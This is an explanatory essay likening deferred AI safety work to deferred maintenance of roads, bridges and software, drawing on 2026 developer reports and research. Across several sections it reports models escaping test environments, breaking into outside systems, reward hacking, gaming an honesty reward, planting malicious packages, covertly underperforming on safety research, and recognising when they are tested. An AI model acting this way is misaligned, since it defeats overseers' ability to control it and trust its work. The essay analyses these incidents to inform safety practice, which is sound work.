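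Researchers can also compare developers by attacking their models' safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models this way. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. This is a fairly modest request, since a developer can't easily object that such defences are impossible, but a company isn't obliged to adopt them merely because its competitors have.

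Laws can require safety work even from developers that never promised it. Williams and Freund report that companies' safety policies helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 now requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. California passed it after the disputes over GPT-4o and o3, and the reporting on the cases above contains no accusation that a developer broke any of these laws. For now, the argument that developers had a duty to do the work they left undone is based mostly on their own promises, policies and safety claims.

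### Models held back for safety

Developers have also delayed or restricted models so that safety work could catch up. In a small example, OpenAI withheld some of GPT-4o's multimedia features. In 2026, it first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, then released it publicly on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their hacking abilities. Because the government prompted the limits on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models, they are little evidence of how long either company would have waited on its own.

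OpenAI has also restricted models before release. It paused internal access to one long-running model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI reports that in one case, the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so it could upload its work to a public website. The company restored access after adding new evaluations and monitoring. This resembles closing a bridge after finding a crack, except that OpenAI found the problem through use rather than a scheduled inspection.

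Later in 2026, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it worked on new safeguards. Altman blamed "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. In September, after another model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino.

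## Whether postponed safety work accumulates

A pause like OpenAI's gives staff time to catch up on safety work. How much they have to catch up on depends on whether postponed work still needs doing and accumulates, which is the comparison's second claim. Wallich and Douglas write in *Position* that safety debt "is accumulating rapidly in frontier AI systems". A list of skipped tests isn't enough to establish this, because a developer might run a skipped test the following month or withdraw the model before the result matters.

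A backlog is what economists call a stock, a quantity that carries over from one period to the next, like the water in a bath. It changes as follows:

next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new items − finished items − lapsed items

Suppose that 100 new items of safety work fall due each month, such as evaluations to run or training environments to check. Staff finish 80, and 10 lapse, meaning that they stop mattering before anybody does them. The backlog then grows by 10 items a month, or 120 a year, even though staff finish most of the work.

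Lapsing can also stop a backlog from growing. Suppose a tenth of the backlog lapses each month, while staff finish 20 fewer items than arrive. A backlog of 100 loses 10 items to lapsing and grows by 10, but a backlog of 200 loses 20 and stays the same size. Without lapsing, the backlog would grow by 20 items every month for as long as the owner kept the asset.

### What lapses when a developer retires a model

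Most postponed bridge repairs still need to be done later, because the bridge stays open for decades and traffic keeps crossing the joint that needs repair. A repair stops being necessary only if the owner closes or demolishes the bridge.

AI developers often replace a model within months. Once a developer has retired the old model and nobody can run it, the safety tests skipped on that model no longer need doing. For example, nobody needs to find out whether its filters worked in Korean, or fix them if they didn't. However, retirement doesn't undo any harm the model has already done, and a skipped test might have taught the developer something about the next model.

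Missing tests stop mattering only when a model is completely retired. If a developer removes a model from its public app but lets staff or a few business customers keep using it, the tests still matter to those users. A developer that has published a model's weights can't retire the model, since anyone who downloaded them can keep running it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, so for downloaded weights both the finished and the lapsed items in the equation may be close to zero.

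### What carries over to the next model

Much unfinished safety work concerns tools and knowledge that a developer reuses from model to model. When a developer retires a model, it keeps the training environments, the code and its staff's access to its computers, along with any faults in them.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that affected the training of three models. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Overseers can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is really doing. The error let the system that scored Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during training see the model's chain of thought in about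 8 per cent of training episodes. It had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood guesses that staff could have spotted the error in the earlier models within a few hours, though it calls its reconstruction of events speculation.

The effects of such an error might persist even after the developer fixes the code and retires the three models. Redwood points out that if a developer uses these models' reasoning as starting material for training later ones, the later models could partly inherit the tendency to obscure their reasoning.

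Faults in test infrastructure can also carry over from one model to the next. According to Anthropic, misconfigured cybersecurity tests from one outside partner gave four Claude models internet access they weren't supposed to have. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, but the company didn't begin the investigation that uncovered the problem until July. During those months, each new model that took the partner's tests was exposed to the same kind of mistake.

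Access rights last until somebody removes them, so an account that can open the system holding one model's weights can usually still open it when the next model's weights arrive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's recent security work included cutting the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data, and retiring old infrastructure settings and shared internal services.

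Unanswered research questions carry over. After the open-internet tests, Anthropic investigated why its models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. It examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Its newest models nevertheless show less of this "biased reasoning", although the company had not been tracking it closely. Anthropic suspects the improvement came from changes it made to its training environments for other reasons. An unanswered question can therefore partly lapse by becoming less urgent, but a developer can hardly count on that.

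### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

The closest known case of a growing safety backlog at an AI developer comes from an account Anthropic published on 31 August 2026. The backlog consisted of reinforcement learning environments that needed checking. A faulty environment may invite reward hacking, or be impossible to complete without it, and Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

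Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in that model's training, and has since built tools to catch undesirable behaviour in this kind of training. It started with a handful of automated classifiers and eventually had software review every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026 this system was "under strain". The company was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide whether each environment the software flagged was really faulty, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them.

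In February, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model had already started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model learned these behaviors, and changed the training environments that had caused them.

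Ordinary technical debt added to Anthropic's backlog of safety work. Anthropic discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the chain of thought, which is probably the error that Redwood describes. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments, and while investigating found other faults that it blames on "messy code accumulating over time".

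In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments, those in live use for training, for about a month. It overhauled the software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must now meet. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to be recertified before entering another training run. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them.

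The freeze reduced the flow of new items while staff worked through the old ones. A bridge owner can't do this, because steel keeps rusting while the crew catches up on repairs. Developers choose to create most new training environments, so they can stop adding them whenever they are willing to accept slower progress. They have less control over other items, such as attack methods that outsiders discover.

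To see what faulty environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. No publicly available model that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that faulty environments deserve attention, but it can't show how much harm the April backlog would have done, because the 80 environments were chosen for their faults.

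### The staff reassignment

Anthropic had a separate backlog in security. In early April it concluded that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that the existing access controls were no longer suitable. The company also kept adding infrastructure that needed protection.

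Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presents the move alongside changes made after the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. But the move began in April, months before that disclosure, as Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to a backlog it could already see rather than to an accident.

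Both efforts support the claim that safety work can pile up. Anthropic had more environments to check than it could handle, and some of the faults came from code that had been deteriorating for a long time. But the company doesn't give the number of environments or the size of the backlog from month to month, so nobody outside can tell how fast it grew. The figure of over 10 per cent is the share that Anthropic flagged during the freeze. Some of those faults may have been waiting for attention, while others may have been found only because staff were looking harder.

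This is also a company's account of itself, published when it had good reason to look careful. Anthropic suspects that its checks on environments prevented worse incidents, but outsiders can't confirm this from what it has published. The account does include some unflattering details. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, other flawed environments escaped detection, and the security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Redwood's criticism comes from outside the company but relies on Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, but it covers the incidents rather than the backlog.

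A burst of work like this clears the backlog but doesn't necessarily change the rates at which items enter and leave it. If a developer cleared its whole backlog in April and then went back to 100 new items, 80 finished and 10 lapsed each month, it would be 120 items behind again a year later. Anthropic's new specification and review process might prevent that by reducing the number of faulty environments or speeding up the checks. At the end of August, though, some high-risk environments it had paused over the summer were still waiting for manual review, and others were waiting for a better monitor.

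Three months later, Anthropic moved staff again. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a "higher standard of safety". He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A higher standard adds work to a backlog even if nothing has got worse, so the second reassignment doesn't show that the spring's work failed.

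OpenAI also used its own two-week training pause to catch up, hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Whether replacing models clears the backlog

The objection that developers replace their models too quickly for a backlog to become serious is partly right. Suppose that each model leaves 50 items unfinished, 30 specific to that model and 20 involving shared code and environments. The 30 lapse when the developer retires the model, and the next model adds 30 of its own, so this part of the backlog never grows. The shared part grows from 20 items to 40 with the second model and 60 with the third, unless somebody stops to clear it, as Anthropic did in April.

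A replacement can also fix problems in the model itself. Anthropic gave several models a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the difference between the models is large.

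However, every new model also creates new items. The developer has to repeat its evaluations, and a more capable model may need new kinds of tests. Safeguards that worked before may stop working, and Wallich and Douglas complain that developers often choose safety measures that don't scale to more advanced and less transparent models. Releasing models more often doesn't avoid this, because the old model's items lapse sooner and the new model's items fall due sooner.

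Mythos 5 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of runs of the same exercise. During development, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early environments designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. The company wasn't sure the environments were good, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It released a version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable. After further experiments, Anthropic decided that leaving them out had been a mistake and had probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

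## Whether postponed safety work costs more later

A developer that regrets a training decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, can correct it in a later model. The comparison's third claim is that such corrections cost more the longer the developer postpones them, which would mean that safety debt accrues interest in Wallich and Douglas's sense. Engineers have debated the same claim about roads and software, and some of their findings apply to AI.

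### Roads and buildings

An asphalt surface keeps water out of the gravel and soil that carry the weight of traffic. Once the surface cracks, rain softens the layers underneath, so each passing lorry bends the surface further and widens the crack. In cold places the trapped water also freezes and pushes the road apart. A crew can seal a crack cheaply while the damage is only at the surface. After the base has gone soft, sealing is useless and the crew has to dig up the road, which is a much bigger and more expensive job.

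The rule that a dollar of deferred maintenance costs four dollars later owes a lot to a chart that road agencies have copied for decades. In the usual version, a road loses 40 per cent of its quality over the first three quarters of its life, and another 40 per cent over the next 12 per cent. Renovation that would cost $1 at the end of the first period costs $4 or $5 at the end of the second. On a road built to last 20 years, the second period lasts about two and a half years, so a fourfold rise is nearly 80 per cent a year. Waiting adds little to the cost during most of the first 15 years, or after the road has failed, when the owner already has to rebuild it.

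The evidence that postponed maintenance costs more later is much stronger than the evidence for how much more. Researchers have measured how fast roads deteriorate and how long repairs last. In the US government's Long-Term Pavement Performance programme, for example, crews applied seals and thin overlays to test sections across North America, and the treatments generally lasted longer on pavement that was still in good condition. Estimating the cost of delay from such measurements also requires local prices, and the result varies with traffic, weather and road materials. A fair comparison would also count the repeated seals that a well-kept road needs, and would discount the later bill, since the owner can earn a return on the money before spending it.

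Facilities managers quote the same ratio for buildings, often relying on a consultant's claim. The ratio can't hold for every job, since a worn carpet costs about as much to replace next year as it does now.

Given the shape of the deterioration curve, the most urgent road repairs, on cost grounds, are those about to become bigger jobs. Road agencies' planning software therefore usually gives priority to roads in good condition. Agencies that start with their worst roads often find that by the time they finish, the good ones have deteriorated.

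### Software

Mistakes in software can become more expensive to fix over time, even though code doesn't physically decay, because programmers build on them. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals written as if the code were right. The best-known graph of this effect is in the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. It used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed the cost of fixing a mistake rising about 100-fold before the software reached the customer. The cost rose much less for small projects.

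*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the evidence behind the curve and found surprisingly little. It identified nine sources with data from real projects, including the four in Boehm's book, and nearly every later citation led back to that book or to related work by Boehm. Most of the underlying data was no longer available to check. One later paper had listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four were made-up examples. Programmers still believed in the effect. In a small survey covering 11 rules of thumb, professionals agreed most strongly that requirements errors cost the most to fix when they are found in production.

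Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of two months. The programmers had logged their working time and recorded the stages at which they introduced and removed each mistake. If Boehm's curve applied, mistakes that survived into late testing should have taken far longer to fix.

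In most comparisons, mistakes did not take significantly longer to fix when they were found later. A design mistake took a median of 11 minutes to fix during design review and 13 during system testing. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing, but individual times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant rise was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix if found when reviewing the requirements and 24 if found when programmers tested individual units of code, an increase by a factor of three, far less than 100.

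The result has serious limits. All 171 projects used the same development method, which emphasises early review, and the institute that promotes the method employed two of the four researchers. The data also stop before delivery, so they don't cover the cost of a fix once customers depend on the software. An earlier report from the telecoms company Nortel had found that costs rose steeply at that point.

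Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the effect isn't universal. They suspect that modern tools and shorter development cycles have weakened it, and that it may still occur in very large systems. On an aircraft carrier, for example, bad early decisions about the ship's basic design may be too expensive to reverse, while programmers can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays.

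### Safety built in during training and safety added later

A frontier model divides in a similar way. Filters and monitors are software around the model, so a developer can replace them without changing the model itself. Pretraining is more like the carrier's hull. If a developer regrets including some of the text, the only sure way to remove its effects is to train a new model from the start.

Several research groups have tested how much this matters by training small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that never learned about biological threats would be safer to publish than one that learned about them and then had the knowledge suppressed. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. A simple program first flagged any document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms. In one version, they discarded every flagged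 document. In another, for the last part of training, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

For comparison, the researchers took a model trained on everything and suppressed the same knowledge afterwards, using some of the best available methods. They then tried to undo the safeguards in both kinds of model by fine-tuning them (training them further) on scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This was more than ten times what the later methods withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid the later suppression, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

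A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a later method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material, made this much harder. So some late work does what early work can't, although no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

These results allow a rough estimate of what delay costs. A developer that decides on filtering before pretraining pays less than 1 per cent extra for computing. If it decides afterwards and won't accept a weaker substitute, it pays for the filtering plus a second training run, which is more than 100 times as much. That increase is about as steep as Boehm's curve, but it happens all at once when pretraining begins, and the cost falls again when the developer trains its next model from scratch. A developer that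 has just missed that point is like an owner whose road has already failed, because further delay adds little to the cost, though it prolongs the danger.

Two studies from 2026 found larger gaps, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only weakened it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered model did no better than guessing on medical exam questions, and its scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably. Filtering was also about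 ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a leading form of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps came one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. With about a billion parameters, the figures were:

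| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and nearly 14 times as much as unlearning afterwards. In the smallest model, it took only three times as much as filtering, so the advantage of starting early may grow with model size. Still, 2 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, so an attacker with a modest budget would get through all three defences.

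These experiments measured how well early and late methods resist attack, and the late methods were weaker. None of them compared the cost of doing the same job at two different dates, so the conclusion that delay raises costs follows only if the developer needs the stronger protection. A company may not need it if it keeps its weights private and can watch for attempts to extract dangerous knowledge, but it has much more reason to want that protection if it publishes its weights.

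### Work that can wait until late in training

Results on models' behaviour support the claim less than results on their knowledge do. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, introducing safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it or after 60 per cent. They varied only this timing. The material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusing harmful requests.

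No start time was best in every case. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that first saw the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were usually the safest. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that rejects text the model itself classifies as harmful. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn from safety material, though they haven't tested this explanation. The models that started earlier weren't consistently safer, even though they saw more safety material overall.

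Glarou and Jaggi found a similar pattern even for knowledge. Medical knowledge was harder to restore when suppression started later in pretraining. Starting early did less damage to the model's other abilities, and in a model with 521 million parameters it kept about 85 per cent of the late start's resistance to restoration. Starting early was the better tradeoff there, but not for the reason one would expect from the maintenance comparison.

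*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker support still for starting early. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on millions of invented documents about AI systems behaving well under pressure. They then posed dilemmas with one acceptable choice and one misaligned choice, such as avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. After the usual post-training, the share was 13.2 per cent for models that had seen such documents throughout base training, and 15.2 per cent for models that had read roughly a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of base training.

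Waiting therefore took less compute and worked nearly as well. A developer can add documents like these to a base model it already has, without repeating the earlier training. However, Tice and colleagues tested simple multiple-choice dilemmas and had the resources for only one training run per version. In all these studies, "late" still means before release, and the models are far smaller than frontier models.

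The experiments cover only training, so they don't show whether postponed evaluations and security work become more expensive. If delay does make security work more expensive, the most likely cause is the one behind Boehm's curve. When staff build new tools around loose access rules, the company has to fix each tool when it tightens the rules. This is plausible and fits Anthropic's account of its spring security drive, but nobody has measured it. A skipped evaluation may cost no more to run a month later, but fixing the problems it reveals may cost much more if the developer has since trained another model on the same faulty environments.

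### The case for waiting

Some work takes less effort or gives better results if it is done later. The philosopher Toby Ord made the general argument in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). He calls people working on a danger decades away "nearsighted" because they can't yet see what form it will take, so much of their effort may go into the wrong problem. A researcher who waits will know more about the systems that need to be safe.

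Ord also identified work that is more valuable when done early. A field's direction is easier to change before people have committed to it. Training researchers and recruiting others take time to produce results. Some research has to be done in sequence because each result depends on the last, so hiring a thousand people at the end can't replace years of steady progress. In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on this groundwork and leaving more of the detailed research on specific risks until later.

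That decade is over, so his argument gives developers little reason to postpone work on models they are about to release. It applies better to research on systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI's four-year pledge to its Superalignment team was an intermediate case, because the team was meant to prepare for much more capable models.

Automation offers a newer reason to wait. If AI systems can do safety research, the work might soon cost a fraction of what it does now. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

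In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) set its agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, in small open models. The agents repeatedly proposed methods and tested them against a benchmark. They reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable, and their best methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to attempt the same task. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the humans. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

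Eight hours is a short time for a person to do research, so the comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. More importantly, someone had already found each of the ten failures and developed a score that showed whether a fix was working. The result gives fairly good reason to expect cheaper repairs for known faults, but little reason to postpone finding and measuring new ones, because the agents depend on that work.

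### Why developers can't count on automation

Judging which research is worth doing has proved harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models and found no improvement. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

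OpenAI reported a more worrying problem that month in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

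OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and thought that an open refusal would often have been right. That makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't help a developer that has postponed safety work expecting AI to do it. Such a developer needs AI it can trust with safety research, and establishing that trust is part of the postponed work. The amount of safety work needed may also grow while AI tools improve.

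The cost of fixing well-understood failures will probably fall, perhaps quickly. The cost of discovering unknown failures, or of showing that a very capable model is safe, could rise or fall.

### A break-even rule

Wallich and Douglas argue that even where the work does get cheaper, a developer who postpones it can later pay off only the principal and interest on the safety debt, not the exposure. If somebody uses the model to do harm in the meantime, fixing the model cheaply afterwards won't undo that harm.

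A simple calculation combines the two considerations. Suppose a job costs C today and a developer is thinking of postponing it for a year. The cost will change by a proportion g, which is negative if the work gets cheaper. Money has a discount rate r, roughly what the developer could earn on it during the year. The bill in today's money is then C(1 + g)/(1 + r), and the saving from delay is the difference between that and C. Against this stands the expected harm, which is the chance p that the open gap leads to a disaster during the year, multiplied by the loss L. Waiting pays only if:

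C − C(1 + g)/(1 + r) > pL

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the work costing $10 million now, a discount rate of 10 per cent, and a disaster causing $1 billion of damage.

| Change in the cost of the work over the year | Saving from waiting | Waiting pays only if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to nothing | $10 million | 1% |
| Falls by 40% | about $4.5 million | about 0.45% |
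| Stays the same | about $0.9 million | about 0.09% |
| Rises by 10% | nothing | never pays |
| Quadruples | a loss of about $26 million | never pays |

The size of the possible loss matters more than the forecast cost of the work. Even if AI agents were certain to do the job for free next year, the developer should wait only if the chance of disaster this year is under 1 per cent. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. Postponing work on a minor fault, or on a model that only a few trusted people can use, may be sensible even if the cost of the work hardly changes.

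The rule leaves out the revenue that a developer earns by launching early. It also assumes that the work would prevent the disaster entirely and be just as effective a year later. The second assumption doesn't hold for filtering when a developer needs strong protection against tampering, unless the developer is willing to train the model again.

The rule is also hard to apply to evaluations. To use it, a developer must estimate the chance of disaster, largely by testing the model. If the developer postpones the tests because the risk seems low, it is relying on an estimate that the tests were supposed to provide.

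## Finding neglected safety work when nothing looks worn

A good deal of physical neglect is hard to see, so building owners also need an inspection to know what work they are putting off. The comparison's fourth claim is that an inspection will find that work. The usual objection is that software doesn't rust. An inspector can see a cracked beam or a stained ceiling, but the weights of a badly neglected model look just like those of a carefully tested one. This objection assumes that physical neglect is easy to see.

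### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers divide equipment failures into evident and hidden ones. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, illustrates the difference with a car. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can stick open unnoticed. If a furnace then malfunctions and the valve can't cut off its fuel, the result is a deadly fire rather than an expensive shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, published the essay as its author's own view.

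Many AI safeguards resemble a refinery's emergency valve because their failures can go unnoticed. Users will soon complain if a chatbot gives rude answers, but if its filter fails to block weapons advice in Korean, hardly anybody will find out except a tester or a person who wants the advice. The absence of visible rust on AI safeguards therefore matters less than it seems to. Developers have to rely on proof tests, as refineries already do for their emergency valves.

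The engineer is more worried that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones, a risk that repairing a valve doesn't carry. Developers use "honeypot" tests, which put a model in a simulated situation where it has some reason to deceive its trainers. If the model deceives them, they have learned something important. But if they then train it to pass such tests, it may become either more honest or better at deception, and they can no longer use the honeypot to tell which.

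### Testing a device that sits idle

Engineers have a standard approximation for how often a rarely used protective device will be out of order when somebody needs it:

average chance of being out of order ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A valve with a failure rate of 0.02 a year fails once in 50 years on average. If the owner tests it every year, the chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a successful test to about 2 per cent just before the next one, and averages about 1 per cent. If the owner tests it every five years, the chance rises to about 10 per cent before each test and averages about 5 per cent. Skipping four tests out of five therefore makes the valve about five times as likely to be out of order in an emergency, though it looks no different.

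*Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, sets out the formula's assumptions (PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand"). The formula assumes that failures happen at random at a constant average rate, that each fault stays hidden until the next test or emergency, and that the device is as good as new after every test. Engineers also need to know the failure rate, which they can learn from a large number of similar devices. In one of the chapter's examples, the owner of a single component would test it every year for about 56 years before finding a fault, but engineers at a plant with 25 of them could expect to find a fault roughly every two years.

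Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that the formula works only when emergencies are rare, at most about one a year. The aim is for a test to reveal the fault before an emergency occurs. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* also shows why it matters which faults a test can detect. Its example is a valve with a failure rate of 0.016 a year, which the plant can test fully only during a shutdown every four years. On average, the valve is out of order 3.2 per cent of the time. Moving it part of the way every three months reveals whether it is stuck, though not whether it closes completely, and cuts the figure to 1.5 per cent. Moving it every hour would cut the figure only to 1.4 per cent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't detect.

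Most of these assumptions don't hold for a model. Its weights don't decay, so any fault in them was already there when training ended. Repeating a thorough test under the same conditions will find little that it missed the first time. Nobody knows a failure rate for models, since every copy of a model is identical and developers replace the design within months. Emergencies are not rare, because people try to get round a popular chatbot's filters every day, and one of them may well find a fault before the developer does.

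HSE's point about partial tests doesn't depend on decay, so it does apply to AI. A developer that tests its filter only in English won't learn how well the filter works in Korean, even if it repeats the tests every hour.

### When test results stop applying

A developer can't test a model once and keep relying on the results, because the way the model is used changes. Developers connect models to new tools and let them work on longer tasks. New customers use them in ways nobody tried before release, and attackers discover new tricks. Any of these changes can make an old test result irrelevant even if the weights stay the same, just as a bridge that an engineer approved for 20-tonne lorries may not hold 40-tonne ones.

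For example, a developer might train and test a model for safe behaviour in exchanges of a few pages, and later let it work alone for hours while it rereads everything it has done so far. The old results are still accurate, but only for short exchanges.

Anthropic found a difference of this kind in Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Its instructions included a false statement that it had no internet access, and it kept claiming that the network it could reach was simulated. Afterwards, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A tester who used only these excerpts would have concluded that Mythos 5 could tell a real network from a fake one, but during a run of many hours it had interpreted the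 same evidence as part of a simulation. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning, so the length of the run may have mattered less than what the model had already concluded. The company is now extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of turns.

An auditor can fairly easily find out whether a developer has neglected to retest a model. The auditor needs the date of the last test and the date when the developer last changed the model's tools or limits, and doesn't have to understand the weights. A retest is due when the tools or limits change, whereas most building inspections follow a calendar. Finding out whether the model would pass is much harder, partly because it may be able to detect the test.

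### Models that recognise a test

Inspecting a valve doesn't change whether it is stuck, but frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and could behave differently when tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

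Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

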